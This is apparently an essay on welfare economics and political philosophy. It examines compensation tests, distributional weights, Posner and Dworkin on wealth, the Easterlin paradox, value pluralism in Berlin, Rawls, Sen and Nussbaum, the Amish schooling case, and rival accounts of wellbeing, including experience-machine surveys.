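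A move from P to Q helps Eve and hurts Adam, but Eve could give Adam one of her two fish. She would still have one fish, as she did under P, and he would have a loaf and a fish, which he prefers to two loaves. The move therefore passes the test. Moving back from Q to P helps Adam and hurts Eve, but Adam could give Eve one of his two loaves. He would still have one loaf, as he did under Q, and she would have a loaf and a fish, which she prefers to two fish. That move also passes, so a government that followed the test could switch back and forth for ever.

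Scitovsky proposed approving a change only if it passes the original test and its reversal does not. Feldman shows that this version has its own problems, and that adding up people's money gains is even more prone to contradiction than the original test. The contradictions disappear in special cases, such as when relative prices stay the same. That assumption may be accurate enough for a bypass, but probably not for a reform of the whole tax system. Feldman concludes that applied economists have to hope that price changes are small and take a leap of faith.

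### Should governments use weights?

Many economists accept that a pound matters more to the poor but still oppose weights. They would choose projects by their unweighted costs and benefits and leave redistribution to taxes and welfare payments. Suppose a project would cost the richer person £900 and give the poorer one £100. With the weights above, the loss is 0.009 and the gain is 0.01, so the project passes the weighted test even though it wastes £800. A direct transfer of £900 would cost the richer person the same and do the poorer one nine times as much good.

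This is a good argument if the government would make the transfer. If parliament refuses, the official cannot use the transfer to justify ignoring weights. She also cannot assume that gains and losses will even out over many projects, because richer people can offer more for whatever they want, so unweighted analysis will tend to keep favouring them.

Governments have both adopted and rejected weighting costs and benefits by income. In November 2023 the US government revised Circular A-4, its guidance on analysing regulations. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) describes how the new version let agencies use weights based on how much an extra dollar is worth at different incomes. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) defends the method, and its author worked on the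 first such analysis in the Federal Register, at the Food and Drug Administration in 2024. But *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025) reports that most of the nine experts who reviewed the proposal thought its fundamental changes on distribution were unwise. The government rescinded the revision in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. In Britain, HM Treasury includes distributional effects in its definition of social value, and Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* welcomes the 2026 *Green Book* for encouraging weights more strongly than before.

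### Posner and Dworkin on wealth

Most economists treat these sums as a practical guide. Richard Posner, an American law professor who became a federal judge in 1981, went further and defended wealth maximisation as an ethical standard. He defined wealth as the value of everything in a society, rather than as GDP, and measured that value by what people would pay for things or, if they already owned them, what they would accept to part with them.

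In *Utilitarianism, Economics, and Legal Theory* (1979), Posner argued that this standard avoids some of the worst implications of utilitarianism. If a thief would enjoy a necklace more than its owner does, a utilitarian has some reason to let him keep it. For Posner, the thief's enjoyment counts only if he is willing and able to pay the owner's price. To get the money, he normally has to produce something other people want, so Posner thought the standard encouraged hard work and honest dealing. He later added an argument from consent. Someone who buys a losing lottery ticket has no complaint, and people who can expect to gain from efficient laws may similarly have accepted the risk of losing under them. But nobody asks most citizens whether they accept the laws, so they have not chosen the risk as a ticket buyer has.

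Posner was open about the drawbacks of his view. He imagined a scarce hormone that could save a poor family's child from dwarfism, or make a rich family's child, who would reach normal height anyway, a few inches taller. If the rich family would pay more, the hormone is by his definition more valuable in their hands, even though it would bring the poor family more happiness.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin replied in *Is Wealth a Value?* (1980). He imagined Derek, a poor, sick man whose book is one of his few comforts. Derek would sell it for $2 because he needs medicine. A rich man would pay $3 for it, in case he feels like reading it some day. If an official takes the book from Derek and gives it to the rich man for nothing, the society's wealth rises by $1.

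Posner could say that the official acted wrongly because he violated Derek's rights, but that the extra dollar of wealth is still worth something. Dworkin argued that it is worth nothing. If wealth were valuable in itself, we would see a small improvement in the transfer that the injustice outweighs, but we don't see one.

I think Dworkin is right about this case, but the case does not refute somebody who wants wealth for what it can buy. Richer countries can pay for hospitals and schools, and people with more income have more choices. Dworkin considered this instrumental defence and accepted that a society might do best to aim at wealth even if it really wants something else, as an archer may aim to one side of a target to allow for the wind. But anyone who makes this defence then has to say what the society really wants and show that pursuing wealth achieves more of it than pursuing it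 directly. Posner himself later rested his case mainly on practical results, in *The Problems of Jurisprudence* (1990).

### Does economic growth make people happier?

If the real target is happiness, the instrumental defence depends on evidence that higher incomes make people happier. *The Easterlin Paradox* (Easterlin and O'Connor, 2025) describes a pattern the economist Richard Easterlin found in 1974, in which richer people and richer countries are happier at any given time, but happiness does not trend upwards as incomes grow. His first evidence on changes over time came only from the United States, and later studies added many more countries. The dispute over this pattern is about life satisfaction, since income affects daily mood differently.

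Easterlin's main explanation was that people compare themselves with others, so a pay rise may make one person more satisfied while a rise for everyone leaves satisfaction unchanged. People may also get used to what they have, and growth may bring pollution or weaken communities.

Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged the finding in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (2008). They used data from more countries and related satisfaction to the logarithm of income, so that going from £5,000 to £10,000 goes with about the same gain in satisfaction as going from £50,000 to £100,000. They found a similar relationship within countries, between countries and over time, and no income above which the gains stopped. They also showed that survey questions had changed over the years in Japan, a leading example of growth without rising happiness, and that satisfaction there rose when they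 compared only answers to the same questions. They agreed that Americans had not become happier.

O'Connor (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox*, replies that many critics mistake short-term movements for long-term ones. Satisfaction falls in a recession and recovers afterwards, so it moves with GDP from year to year even if the long-term trend stays the same. To test Easterlin's claim, researchers should compare countries' growth rates with their trends in happiness over at least ten years, and preferably over a full business cycle. Easterlin and O'Connor did this for up to 123 countries and found no statistically significant relationship among either the richer or the poorer countries. Nigeria's GDP per person more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, for example, while its average life satisfaction fell.

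The choice of countries matters. O'Connor puts 13 formerly communist countries in a separate group because their surveys began after the collapse of communism and so cover the recovery but not the fall before it. This is reasonable, but it also removes countries where incomes and satisfaction rose together from the main comparison. O'Connor answers that even within the separate group, happiness did not recover faster in the countries whose economies grew faster.

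It is also unclear how small the effect is. According to O'Connor, even the largest estimate implies that an extra percentage point of growth every year would take about 100 years to raise average happiness by one point. By then, incomes would be about 2.7 times what they would otherwise have been. On the Treasury's estimate for individuals, a person whose income rose that much would gain just under two points. The largest national estimate is therefore about half the individual one, which is not obviously negligible. Nor does a statistically insignificant result show that the true effect is zero. Still, O'Connor's evidence makes it hard to claim that growth reliably produces happiness.

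Another recent challenge concerns the surveys. In *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (2026), Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik argue that people reinterpret the rating scale as their circumstances change, so a 7 today may describe a better life than a 7 in the 1950s. They used old American surveys that also asked people to rate their lives in the past. After correcting for the changing scale, they found that Americans' wellbeing rose substantially from the 1950s to the early 2000s, roughly in line with GDP. The correction relies on people's memories of how they used to feel, which may be biased.

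Growth may also help only in some conditions. O'Connor cites research by Małgorzata Mikucka and colleagues, who found that growth is more likely to go with rising satisfaction when inequality is not increasing and people continue to trust one another. Easterlin thought full employment and a good safety net did more for happiness than growth. He also argued that countries which industrialised early were happier partly because they adopted such policies first. This would explain why rich countries are happier even if growth is not the cause.

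If Easterlin is right, a government that wants output only for the sake of life satisfaction should probably pursue those policies directly. But people may want higher incomes without expecting to rate their lives more highly, perhaps to send their children to university or support a parent abroad. Someone who thinks welfare consists in getting what one wants can count the higher incomes as a gain, even if reported life satisfaction never changes.

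## The case against any single goal

Parents who want a higher income so that a child can go to university care about several things, such as her knowledge, her choice of career and perhaps the family's standing. Neither GDP nor a satisfaction score captures all of this. Isaiah Berlin thought it was hopeless to look for a better measure, because the things people value cannot all be measured on one scale. The American political philosopher John Rawls argued that free citizens would never agree on a single measure, so a state could only impose one. Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum wanted governments to look at what people are able to do with their lives, which no single quantity covers.

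### Berlin on ends that conflict

People want liberty, equality, justice and happiness for their own sakes, not only because each helps them get the others. Berlin mainly used "liberty" to mean being able to act without interference from other people. He accepted that governments must often restrict it, and gave compulsory schooling as an example. But he thought it was a confusion to say that people who give up liberty for equality have gained another kind of freedom. They have more equality and less liberty, and the loss remains even if the trade is worthwhile.

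In a total of happiness, a loss of 2 and a gain of 5 make a gain of 3, and the loss has no further weight. A quarantine order might save many lives and take no happiness from a man who would have stayed at home anyway and doesn't mind the order. On Berlin's view he has still lost some liberty, because officers would stop him if he changed his mind. That loss gives the government a reason to end the order as soon as it can, even if nobody is complaining.

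Berlin also denied that a society could ever realise all of these ends completely. In an address that The New York Review of Books published in 1988, he traced the hope for such a society to three assumptions: every genuine question has one true answer, there is a reliable way to find it, and all the true answers fit together. He thought the last was false, because some of these ends conflict. If wolves are free to do as they like, the lambs die. A judge who gives every offender exactly the sentence he deserves cannot show mercy, however well the state runs its courts. Berlin concluded that a perfect society is incoherent, not just out of reach. He replied that anyone who promises a world where justice and mercy never conflict must mean something else by those words.

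Some of Berlin's examples are weaker than others. In *A Message to the 21st Century* (2014), a short credo he wrote for a 1994 ceremony, he argues that knowledge conflicts with happiness because learning that one has an incurable disease makes nobody happier. Better medicine could remove that conflict, but not the one between justice and mercy. Still, one unavoidable conflict is enough to rule out a society that fully achieves every value.

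Berlin's argument works better against utopians than against utilitarians, who don't claim that everyone can have everything. To answer utilitarians, he must also argue that liberty, justice and happiness cannot all be measured on one scale. His evidence is mostly that when we choose, we seem to face equally ultimate ends. Utilitarians can reply that a choice may be hard only because the options are close in value or we are unsure of the consequences.

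The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin* distinguishes two versions of the claim that values share no general scale. The moderate version holds that people can still compare values in a particular case, while the radical version holds that they cannot compare them at all. According to the entry, Berlin's writings sometimes suggest one and sometimes the other. The radical version would undermine a critic of welfare targets, because if nobody can compare liberty with happiness, nobody can object when a government abolishes free speech to make people very slightly happier. The moderate version is enough to reject a formula such as maximising happiness, and it fits better with Berlin's insistence that values are not mere tastes, like a preference for coffee over champagne.

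Berlin had a political reason for opposing the idea of a perfect society. People who believe that one is possible may think any sacrifice is justified to achieve it, and he blamed that belief for many of the killings of the twentieth century. A civil servant adding up WELLBYs, which are units of wellbeing, need not share that belief. Berlin suspected that utilitarian solutions do good more often than not, and he thought a government's first duty was to avoid extremes of suffering.

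### Rawls on reasonable disagreement

A convinced hedonist may find Berlin simply mistaken about value. Rawls's later argument is harder for her to avoid, because it does not depend on her being wrong. In Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, utilitarianism is an example of a comprehensive doctrine, a view about what is valuable in life as a whole and not only in politics. Catholicism is another. The argument against building a state on any such doctrine goes roughly like this:

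1. Where people are free to think and speak, they will go on holding different comprehensive doctrines. They have to balance many kinds of evidence and many kinds of values, and reasonable people do this differently.
2. A government could therefore keep everyone loyal to one doctrine only by oppression.
3. Political power is the power of all citizens, who share it equally. It is backed by force, and most people are born under it and did not choose to join.
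4. It is therefore unreasonable for some citizens to use that power to impose their doctrine on others who can reasonably reject it.

The conclusion applies to true doctrines too. According to *Justice as Fairness* (Rawls 2001), a citizen can consistently believe that her own view is correct and that it would be wrong to enforce it. Rawls also applied the argument to his own theory. His first book, *A Theory of Justice* (1971), had criticised utilitarianism partly for neglecting the separateness of persons, and described a society whose members all accept his theory as part of their outlook on life. By the time he wrote the closing essay of *Political Liberalism* (2005), he thought such a society was impossible.

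Rawls hoped for an overlapping consensus, in which people with different doctrines support the same principles of justice, each for their own moral reasons. A religious citizen might support freedom of conscience because she thinks God wants faith to be free, while a follower of Mill might support it because he values individuality. Sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants had only a truce, because both believed that rulers should suppress heresy, and either side would have stopped tolerating the other once it was strong enough. We can test whether a group belongs to the consensus by asking whether it would still support the principles if it became the majority.

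Rawls doubted that utilitarians would support secure rights for everyone, since a utilitarian seems to have a reason to suppress a minority's freedoms if doing so would increase total welfare. But he hoped they could accept such rights as the best means to welfare in the long run.

The step about oppression does not seem to follow if it concerns only a government's goal, because a ministry can choose hospitals by their cost per WELLBY without asking anyone to believe in hedonism, just as a Quaker can obey a parliament that funds an army. The better objection is that citizens deserve a justification they could accept, and somebody who thinks that God or duty matters more than happiness could not accept "it makes the total higher" as one. Rawls also aimed the argument mainly at constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice. It counts against writing the greatest happiness into a constitution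 as the final purpose of the state, above freedom of worship, but it gives little reason not to use satisfaction surveys to choose between two bus routes.

### Sen and Nussbaum on capabilities

Rawls still needed some account of what citizens need, whatever they believe, and he relied on goods such as rights, opportunities and income. Sen objected in *Equality of What?* that people differ in what they can do with such goods. Two people might each have £25,000 a year, but if one uses a wheelchair and spends £8,000 on care and transport, that person has only £17,000 left for everything else. Comparing their incomes would miss this difference, and a satisfaction survey might too, if the wheelchair user is cheerful by nature or has learned to expect little.

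Sen therefore proposed looking at what people are able to do and be. In his terms, a person's *functionings* are the things they actually do or are, such as being well fed or taking part in politics. Their *capability* is the range of combinations of functionings they could choose. Two people can have the same functionings but very different capabilities. Someone who fasts and someone who starves may both eat nothing, but only the person fasting could have eaten. Two women may both stay at home with their children, although one could have taken a job and the other's husband forbids it.

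But capabilities are very numerous, and governments cannot promote them all. Nussbaum, who developed the approach partly through work on women's lives in India, gives a list of ten in *Women and Human Development* (2000):

- life
- bodily health
- bodily integrity, including safety from violence
- senses, imagination and thought
- emotions
- practical reason, meaning the ability to plan one's own life
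- affiliation with other people
- living in relation to animals and nature
- play
- control over one's environment, through politics and property

Martha Nussbaum wants constitutions to guarantee everyone a minimum level of each central capability, including bodily safety and play. Because these capabilities differ in kind, a government cannot make up for a lack of bodily safety by providing more opportunities for play.

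Sen uses lists of capabilities himself, but in *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (2004) he objects to one fixed list that theorists draw up before any public discussion. The right list depends on its purpose, since a study of extreme poverty needs a shorter one than a study of disability. It also changes with circumstances. Communicating across the world was hardly urgent in India in 1947, but the internet has made it so. And if a philosopher has settled the list, citizens have nothing left to decide about what their society should value.

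Nussbaum replies that a theory of justice has to specify which freedoms a government should protect, rather than praise freedom in general. Some freedoms are trivial, such as riding a motorcycle without a helmet, and some are harmful, such as a husband's freedom to control his wife. She also describes her list as open to revision and abstract enough for each country to work out the details.

Sen's and Nussbaum's views are closer than they first appear. A public discussion among men only may well leave out women's safety from violence. Sen would say that such a discussion is defective because it excludes half the people. But including women requires education, free speech and a measure of physical safety, so Sen's public reasoning already depends on several items from Nussbaum's list of capabilities. Nussbaum still needs politics to decide how much schooling or health care counts as the minimum.

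Capabilities have also been combined into a single number. With Sen's help, the Pakistani economist Mahbub ul Haq created the Human Development Index, which the United Nations has published since 1990 as a rival to output per head. Sen was reluctant at first to put so much into one figure, but Haq persuaded him that only a figure as crude as national output could compete with it. The index covers health, education and income, each scored from 0 to 1, and someone had to choose how to combine them. Since 2010 statisticians have multiplied the three scores and taken the cube root. A country with 0.7 on each gets 0.7, but one with 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 gets only about 0.62, although its ordinary average is also 0.7.

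### Hidden weights

A utilitarian will say that pluralists always end up weighing values against each other, because even a minister who admires Berlin has to choose. If she ends a curfew an hour earlier, knowing this will lead to 20 more burglaries, she has treated the extra hour of freedom as worth more than preventing them. On this account, she uses weights like everybody else but hides them, so nobody can criticise them. Berlin came close to admitting this when he wrote that we must "weigh and measure, bargain, compromise", trading so much liberty for so much equality.

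However, it does not follow that she was comparing amounts of one thing. If we number her options from worst to best, the numbers show only the order in which she ranked them. They do not explain why she ranked them that way, and we have no reason to treat them as amounts of happiness.

A value's weight also need not stay the same from one decision to the next. In *Pluralism and Liberalism* (1994), Berlin and Williams replied to the political theorist George Crowder, who had argued that on a pluralist view reason cannot determine choices between conflicting values. They agreed that reason does not require one value to win every time, but denied that this leaves us with nothing reasonable to say about a particular case. For example, loyalty may matter more than justice when a friend needs a lift to the airport, and less when he wants you to lie in court. People who disagree about cases will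 probably also disagree about the rule Crowder might prefer, that justice always comes first.

The utilitarian's case is stronger when the same value is on both sides. Suppose one ministry spends £10 million on road safety for every life it saves, while another refuses to fund a treatment that would save a life for every £1 million. Moving £10 million from roads to treatment would save nine more lives. Unless the cases differ in some other way, pluralists should welcome this calculation, since no values conflict. It is less clear that a government could use a similar calculation to decide how much religious freedom to give up for better schooling.

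### The Amish and the school-leaving age

The state of Wisconsin had to make that choice. Its law required children to attend school until they were 16. Three fathers, Jonas Yoder, Wallace Miller and Adin Yutzy, kept their children at home after the eighth grade, when they were 14 or 15. The fathers belonged to Amish communities, which are Christian and live apart from much of modern society. They believed high school would endanger their children's salvation and the Amish way of life. A court fined each father $5. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court ruled in their favour.

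A government with a happiness target could decide whether to let Amish children leave school early by forecasting how satisfied they would be as adults. It would exempt them if leaving early made them more satisfied, and otherwise require them to stay. Many people on both sides would consider the forecast irrelevant. The Amish fathers cared about salvation, and their opponents cared about whether the children would be able to choose another life, even if they never wanted to.

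Pluralists could rely on judgement without a common scale, which is close to what the Court did. It reasoned that one or two more years of school would add little for children who were preparing for Amish life, while compulsory attendance threatened the community's religion. It also relied on the long record of the Amish as a self-sufficient people. Others can examine these reasons, which explain why a newly founded sect might lose a similar case. But they did not convince Justice William Douglas, who dissented in part because only one of the children had told the trial court what she wanted. Someone who gives the children's future choices more weight than the Court did can consider the same reasons and reach the opposite result.

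Another, practical worry is that an inspector who decided family by family how much religion mattered could favour families he liked. Berlin and Williams accept that simple, published rules settle some conflicts of public policy better than individual judgement does, and the conflict over a school-leaving age may be one of them. They add that there is no mechanical way to tell which conflicts these are.

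Sen proposes ranking the options we can and leaving the rest unranked. The table gives invented scores to four options. The second option is based on an arrangement in Pennsylvania under which Amish teenagers attended an Amish vocational school for a few hours a week.

| Option | Education | Religious freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Full attendance until 16 | 9 | 2 |
| Part-time Amish school | 6 | 7 |
| Exemption | 3 | 9 |
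| Fines, with the children still at home | 3 | 4 |

Fines that fail to get the children into school are no better than exemption for education and worse for freedom, so we can reject them without weighing education against freedom. Now suppose citizens value a point of education at anywhere from one to two points of religious freedom. At a weight of one, the part-time school beats exemption by 13 to 12, and at two it wins by 19 to 15. It also wins at every weight in between, so all the citizens can reject exemption. But the part-time school beats full attendance by 13 to 11 at a weight of one and loses by 19 to 20 at two, so the citizens cannot all agree on which of those two is better.

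This answers the charge of hidden weights, because the weights are stated openly and nobody had to agree on a single one. But somebody still had to set limits on them. A supporter of the Court's decision could say that a point of education is worth only half a point of religious freedom, in which case exemption wins. Berlin might also object that scoring the options out of ten already gives liberty and education more precision than they have.

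The two options that remain are full attendance and the part-time school. Parfit (1991), in *Isaiah Berlin*, argues that things without a precise common scale may be imprecisely equal, meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equal. If the two options were exactly equal, adding a free bus to full attendance would make it the better one. Many people would still be undecided, which suggests that the two were never exactly equal. But a government could move from full attendance with a bus to the part-time school, and later to full attendance without a bus. Neither move looks like a mistake, yet the children have lost their bus. To avoid this, the government has to remember what it has already given up.

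A fair procedure can decide what the ranking leaves open. Rawls thought citizens could rarely expect unanimity, so a reasonable constitution has to include voting. Wisconsin's legislature could vote between full attendance and the part-time school, and the losing side would have a reason to obey, because it had an equal say. The vote would not show which option was better. A vote also cannot settle every question about who may vote and on what, such as whether 15-year-olds take part, or whether a non-Amish majority may vote on Amish religious practice at all.

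A government can sometimes reduce the conflict. Nussbaum describes how the Indian state of Kerala used flexible school hours to reach children whose families depended on their work. The part-time Amish school was similar. But once the total is high enough, a planner who considers only the total may have no reason to look for such an arrangement, while someone who thinks both sides have a claim will keep looking.

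### Neutrality is a commitment too

Value pluralism alone does not establish that the state should stay neutral between views of the good life, though many liberals conclude that it should. Allen (2003), in *Isaiah Berlin’s Anti-Procrustean Liberalism*, reports the philosopher John Gray's view that a consistent pluralist must give up any special status for liberalism, since liberty is only one value among many. *Value pluralism does not support liberalism* likewise rejects William Galston's argument that, because there are many incommensurable goods, people should be free to live as they choose. Berlin's case for freedom included the belief that making one's own choices is central to being human. Someone who puts obedience or community first could accept that values conflict and still reject that belief.

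Rawls tried to rely on as little of this as possible, but he did not claim to avoid it entirely. When a believer holds that there is no salvation outside the church and that the state should act accordingly, Rawls replies that enforcing the doctrine is unreasonable, not that the doctrine is false. He concedes that this reply may unavoidably imply that it is false. If eternal life depended on belonging to one church, it would be odd to treat respect for other citizens' judgement as more important.

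The same problem comes up with the Amish. Rawls wanted the state to require little of such groups, mainly that their children learn their rights as citizens, including that leaving one's religion is not a crime. An Amish father might object that even this lesson teaches his daughter to see her faith as one option among several. He would probably have far more freedom than under a state that tried to maximise happiness, but the state would still have taken a side by requiring the lesson.

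## What counts as happiness

A state whose only goal was to make the Amish father's daughter happy would still have to decide what counts as happiness for her. Philosophers give four main answers, and officials would pay attention to different parts of her life depending on which answer they accepted.

Hedonist officials would try to find out how her days feel, for instance whether she enjoys farm work more than she would enjoy algebra, and how often she is lonely or in pain. Officials who held the second view, preference satisfaction, would mostly try to give people more money and options, and treat what people choose or pay for as evidence of what they want.

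The third answer is life satisfaction, which the British Treasury measures in WELLBYs. The daughter might rate her life a 9, even though many of her days are hard, because she thinks it is the life God intends for her. Officials would look for the circumstances that lead to high ratings and try to make those circumstances more common.

On the fourth view, a life is good or bad by standards that do not depend on the opinion of the person living it. Aristotle's word for the good life was *eudaimonia*, which translators render as "happiness" or "flourishing". He argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that it consists in using one's human capacities well, with virtues such as courage and justice, over a complete life. Pleasure normally comes with such activity but is not what makes it good. Many modern philosophers instead list things that make a life good. Derek Parfit's examples in *Reasons and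 Persons* (1984) include knowledge, moral goodness, the development of one's abilities, and having children and being a good parent. If knowledge is on the list, officials have a reason to keep the girl in school, even if she would feel just as cheerful, get everything she wanted and rate her life just as highly if she left.

In a 2020 poll of philosophers, PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 53 per cent of those who answered the question on wellbeing accepted or leaned towards an objective list, 19 per cent towards satisfied desires, and 13 per cent towards hedonism or something close to it. The poll did not offer life satisfaction as an option.

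### Are pleasures amounts of one thing?

Bentham's calculation assumes that the pleasures in a single life are amounts of the same thing. The Scottish philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre denied this in *After Virtue* (1981). *MacIntyre on Morality* quotes his example of drinking Guinness and swimming at Crane's Beach, which he thought do not produce the same pleasant state. A soldier's happiness likewise differs in kind from a monk's. MacIntyre held that "there are no scales of quality or quantity on which to weigh them". If so, telling a young man torn between the army and the monastery to choose the happier life does not help him, because he first has to know which sort of happiness to want.

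Hedonists can reply that pleasures need not share a sensation. Sidgwick thought their common feature is that the person who feels them finds the feeling desirable. A swimmer who would give up two pints of beer for one swim, judging only by how each feels, has compared the two on a common scale.

This reply works well for afternoons at the beach, but it makes the size of a pleasure depend on how much somebody wants it, which brings hedonism closer to the second account. It works less well for whole lives. A man who enters a monastery may come to love silence and find parades absurd, while in the army he might have learned the opposite. Which life is more pleasant would then depend on whether we use his present wants or the wants he would form in one of those lives. A ministry can probably ignore MacIntyre's objection when choosing between a swimming pool and a beer festival. It has more reason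 to consider the objection when designing schools, which help form what people will later enjoy.

### The experience machine

Even if pleasures add up, there may be more to a good life. In *The Experience Machine*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) asked readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experience they liked. They would float in a tank while neuropsychologists stimulated their brains, believing they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Other people could plug in too, so nobody would have to stay out to look after others. If only feelings matter, everybody should plug in, and a government that aims at pleasant feeling should build as many machines as it can.

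Nozick thought we would refuse to spend our lives in a tank that gave us whatever experiences we wanted. He argued that we want to write a novel, not just have the experience of writing one, and that we want to be a certain kind of person, whereas someone in a tank is neither brave nor kind. In 1989 he added that few parents would wish their child a happy life that depended on lies she never discovered, with friends who only pretended to admire her work and a husband who had secret affairs.

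Researchers have since put versions of the offer to survey participants. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave the original offer to 79 first-year students. Felipe De Brigard had reversed it in 2010. His participants, 24 in each group, imagined that they were already in a machine and could leave for real life. One group learned that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, another that it was a multimillionaire artist's life in Monaco. The Chronicle of Higher Education also reports the choices of a group that learned nothing about their real life.

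Weijers then invented Boris, a stranger who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine, including nearly all of his most enjoyable moments. Boris must now choose permanently between life inside the machine and life outside it, and participants were asked which would be best for him. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) asked American adults to imagine being offered a permanent place in a machine. In a second version, their family and friends had all entered machines too.

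| Scenario | Chose the machine |
|---|---|
| Nozick's original offer | 16% |
| Already in the machine, real life in prison | 87% |
| Already in the machine, real life unknown | 46% |
| Already in the machine, real life as a millionaire in Monaco | 50% |
| Boris, much happier in the machine | 55% |
| Boris, equally happy either way | 10% |
| A permanent place for yourself | 42% |
| The same, with family and friends in their own machines | 68% |

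Many people seem to prefer whichever life they already have, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of the students who refused Nozick's offer also rejected part of the scenario, for instance by worrying that the machine might not work properly. Rowland points out that De Brigard's reversal does not remove status quo bias, because it makes the machine the status quo. The story of Boris deals with that problem better, and a small majority still thought the machine was best for him.

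But people who choose the machine for Boris need not be hedonists. They may think contact with reality is good for him but a great deal of extra pleasure is better. De Brigard's results fit this reading, since far more people chose to stay in the machine when their real life was in prison than when it was in Monaco. When Rowland described the two lives as equally happy, 73 of 81 participants chose reality.

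The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy dismisses that result because Rowland did not let participants answer that the two lives were equally good. This seems too harsh, because Rowland asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference which life Boris chose. A better objection is that Boris gives up nothing by choosing reality in this version, so even someone who is 95 per cent sure that only pleasure matters should choose it, in case reality matters too. The result suggests that people give reality some weight, but it does not show how much.

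The 2018 experiment shows that much of the participants' apparent love of reality was attachment to other people. Once family and friends had left, acceptance of the machine rose from 42 to 68 per cent. Weijers thinks these figures weaken the use of the machine as an argument against hedonism, but they can also support Nozick. The machine offered improved copies of everyone the participants loved, so a hedonist should not have minded losing the originals, yet many participants apparently did.

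In an experiment by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, acceptance rose from 29 to 53 per cent when a pill replaced the experience machine, but the pill would change how people felt without cutting them off from the world. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) notes that people already find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. However, people in those worlds meet other real people.

Philosophers are more opposed to entering the experience machine than the public is. In the 2020 poll, 77 per cent of them would refuse and 13 per cent would accept. But their training may not make their answers more reliable. *The experience machine and the expertise defense* reports evidence that philosophers are not immune to the biases of lay people.

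Nozick was too confident about what everybody would choose, but most people seem to care about something besides how their lives feel. A hedonist can answer that these people are mistaken. Bentham could say this fairly easily, but it would be awkward for Mill, who treated what people desire as the only evidence of what is desirable.

### Mistaken and malicious wants

The preference account explains why most people would not be better off in the machine. Someone who wants real friends does not get what she wants from convincing copies. But the account also implies that the minority who want to enter the machine would be better off inside, and that people who want worse things would be better off getting them.

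Some wants rest on mistakes, as when a patient with a cold demands antibiotics, which do nothing against a virus and may upset his stomach. The economist John Harsanyi, in an essay in Sen and Williams's 1982 volume, proposed counting only a person's true preferences, meaning those he would have if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a good state of mind for choosing. The patient wants antibiotics only because he wants to recover, so a doctor who refuses them better serves his true preferences.

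Counting the preferences people would have if fully informed, rather than the ones they actually have, makes the account more plausible but much harder for a government to use. Economists can observe what people buy, but not what they would buy if they knew everything. An official who overrules a smoker may be right about her true preferences, or he may simply dislike smoking. Her protests can't settle which, because he already thinks she is mistaken.

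Malicious wants are a different problem, because more information may not remove them. Suppose a man wants the immigrant family next door to be miserable and fully understands what that would mean for them. Harsanyi excluded preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He thought utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards other people, and goodwill towards the man does not require anyone to help him hurt his neighbours.

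That is a reasonable rule for a government, but it does not follow from the claim that welfare is getting what one wants. If the man most wants the family to be miserable, that claim implies that he gains from their misery. A defender can accept this and say that the state should ignore such gains, but the state would then be maximising only the part of people's welfare that somebody has judged fit to count.

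Harmless wants can be puzzling too. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with a serious illness and, out of sympathy, strongly wanting her to recover. Years later she does, but he never hears of it. It is hard to believe that her recovery made his life better. Many who equate happiness with getting what one wants therefore count only wants about a person's own life, but a wish to live in a more equal country seems to be about both one's own life and everybody else's.

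### Contentment among the deprived

Life satisfaction avoids some of this guesswork because people judge their own lives. But Sen argues that deprived people often learn to expect little and to be grateful for it, so their answers may hide deprivation a government should be looking for. He raises the same objection to pleasure and desire, since people may also stop wanting what they have no hope of getting.

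One of Sen's examples comes from a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows. Sen thought the widows reported less illness because they had come to accept poor health as normal, not because they were healthier. A government that relied on these answers to decide who needed medical care would have given priority to the widowers.

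These answers were about health. How far people adapt when they rate their whole lives is an empirical question, but they do not adapt to everything. Average ratings in the poorest countries are far below those in the richest, so poor people do not generally report that all is well. The psychologist Richard Lucas followed people in Germany and Britain over many years and found that those who became disabled had lastingly lower life satisfaction. But Sen's objection applies even if only one oppressed group has adapted, because a ministry that ranks projects by satisfaction points will see less to gain by helping that group.

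The philosopher L. W. Sumner tried to keep the attractive parts of the account. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), he argued that a person's satisfaction counts fully only if it is authentic, meaning that she knows the relevant facts about her life and judges it by her own values. A wife fails the first condition if she is content only because she has never heard that women may own property. She may fail the second if her family has trained her from childhood to think she deserves nothing.

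Sumner's conditions deal with Sen's clearest cases but leave others open. The Amish daughter's parents also taught her what to want, as did the parents of every child who grew up to value a career. If upbringing alone makes contentment suspect, nobody's answer is reliable. Otherwise, someone has to decide which upbringings undermine a person's judgement, and a satisfaction survey cannot identify them.

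*What Cognitive Interviews Reveal about Life Satisfaction Measurement* reports on interviews with 100 people in the United Kingdom about how they chose their ratings on life satisfaction scales. The results agreed with earlier evidence that the scales work as measures of satisfaction, but many people never used the top of the scale, and major shocks appeared to change what its points meant to them. Suppose a bus driver rates his life 7, loses his sight, and five years later answers 7 again. He may have built a life he likes just as much, or he may mean "7, for a blind man" and think his old life was much better. The ministry would record a full recovery in both cases.

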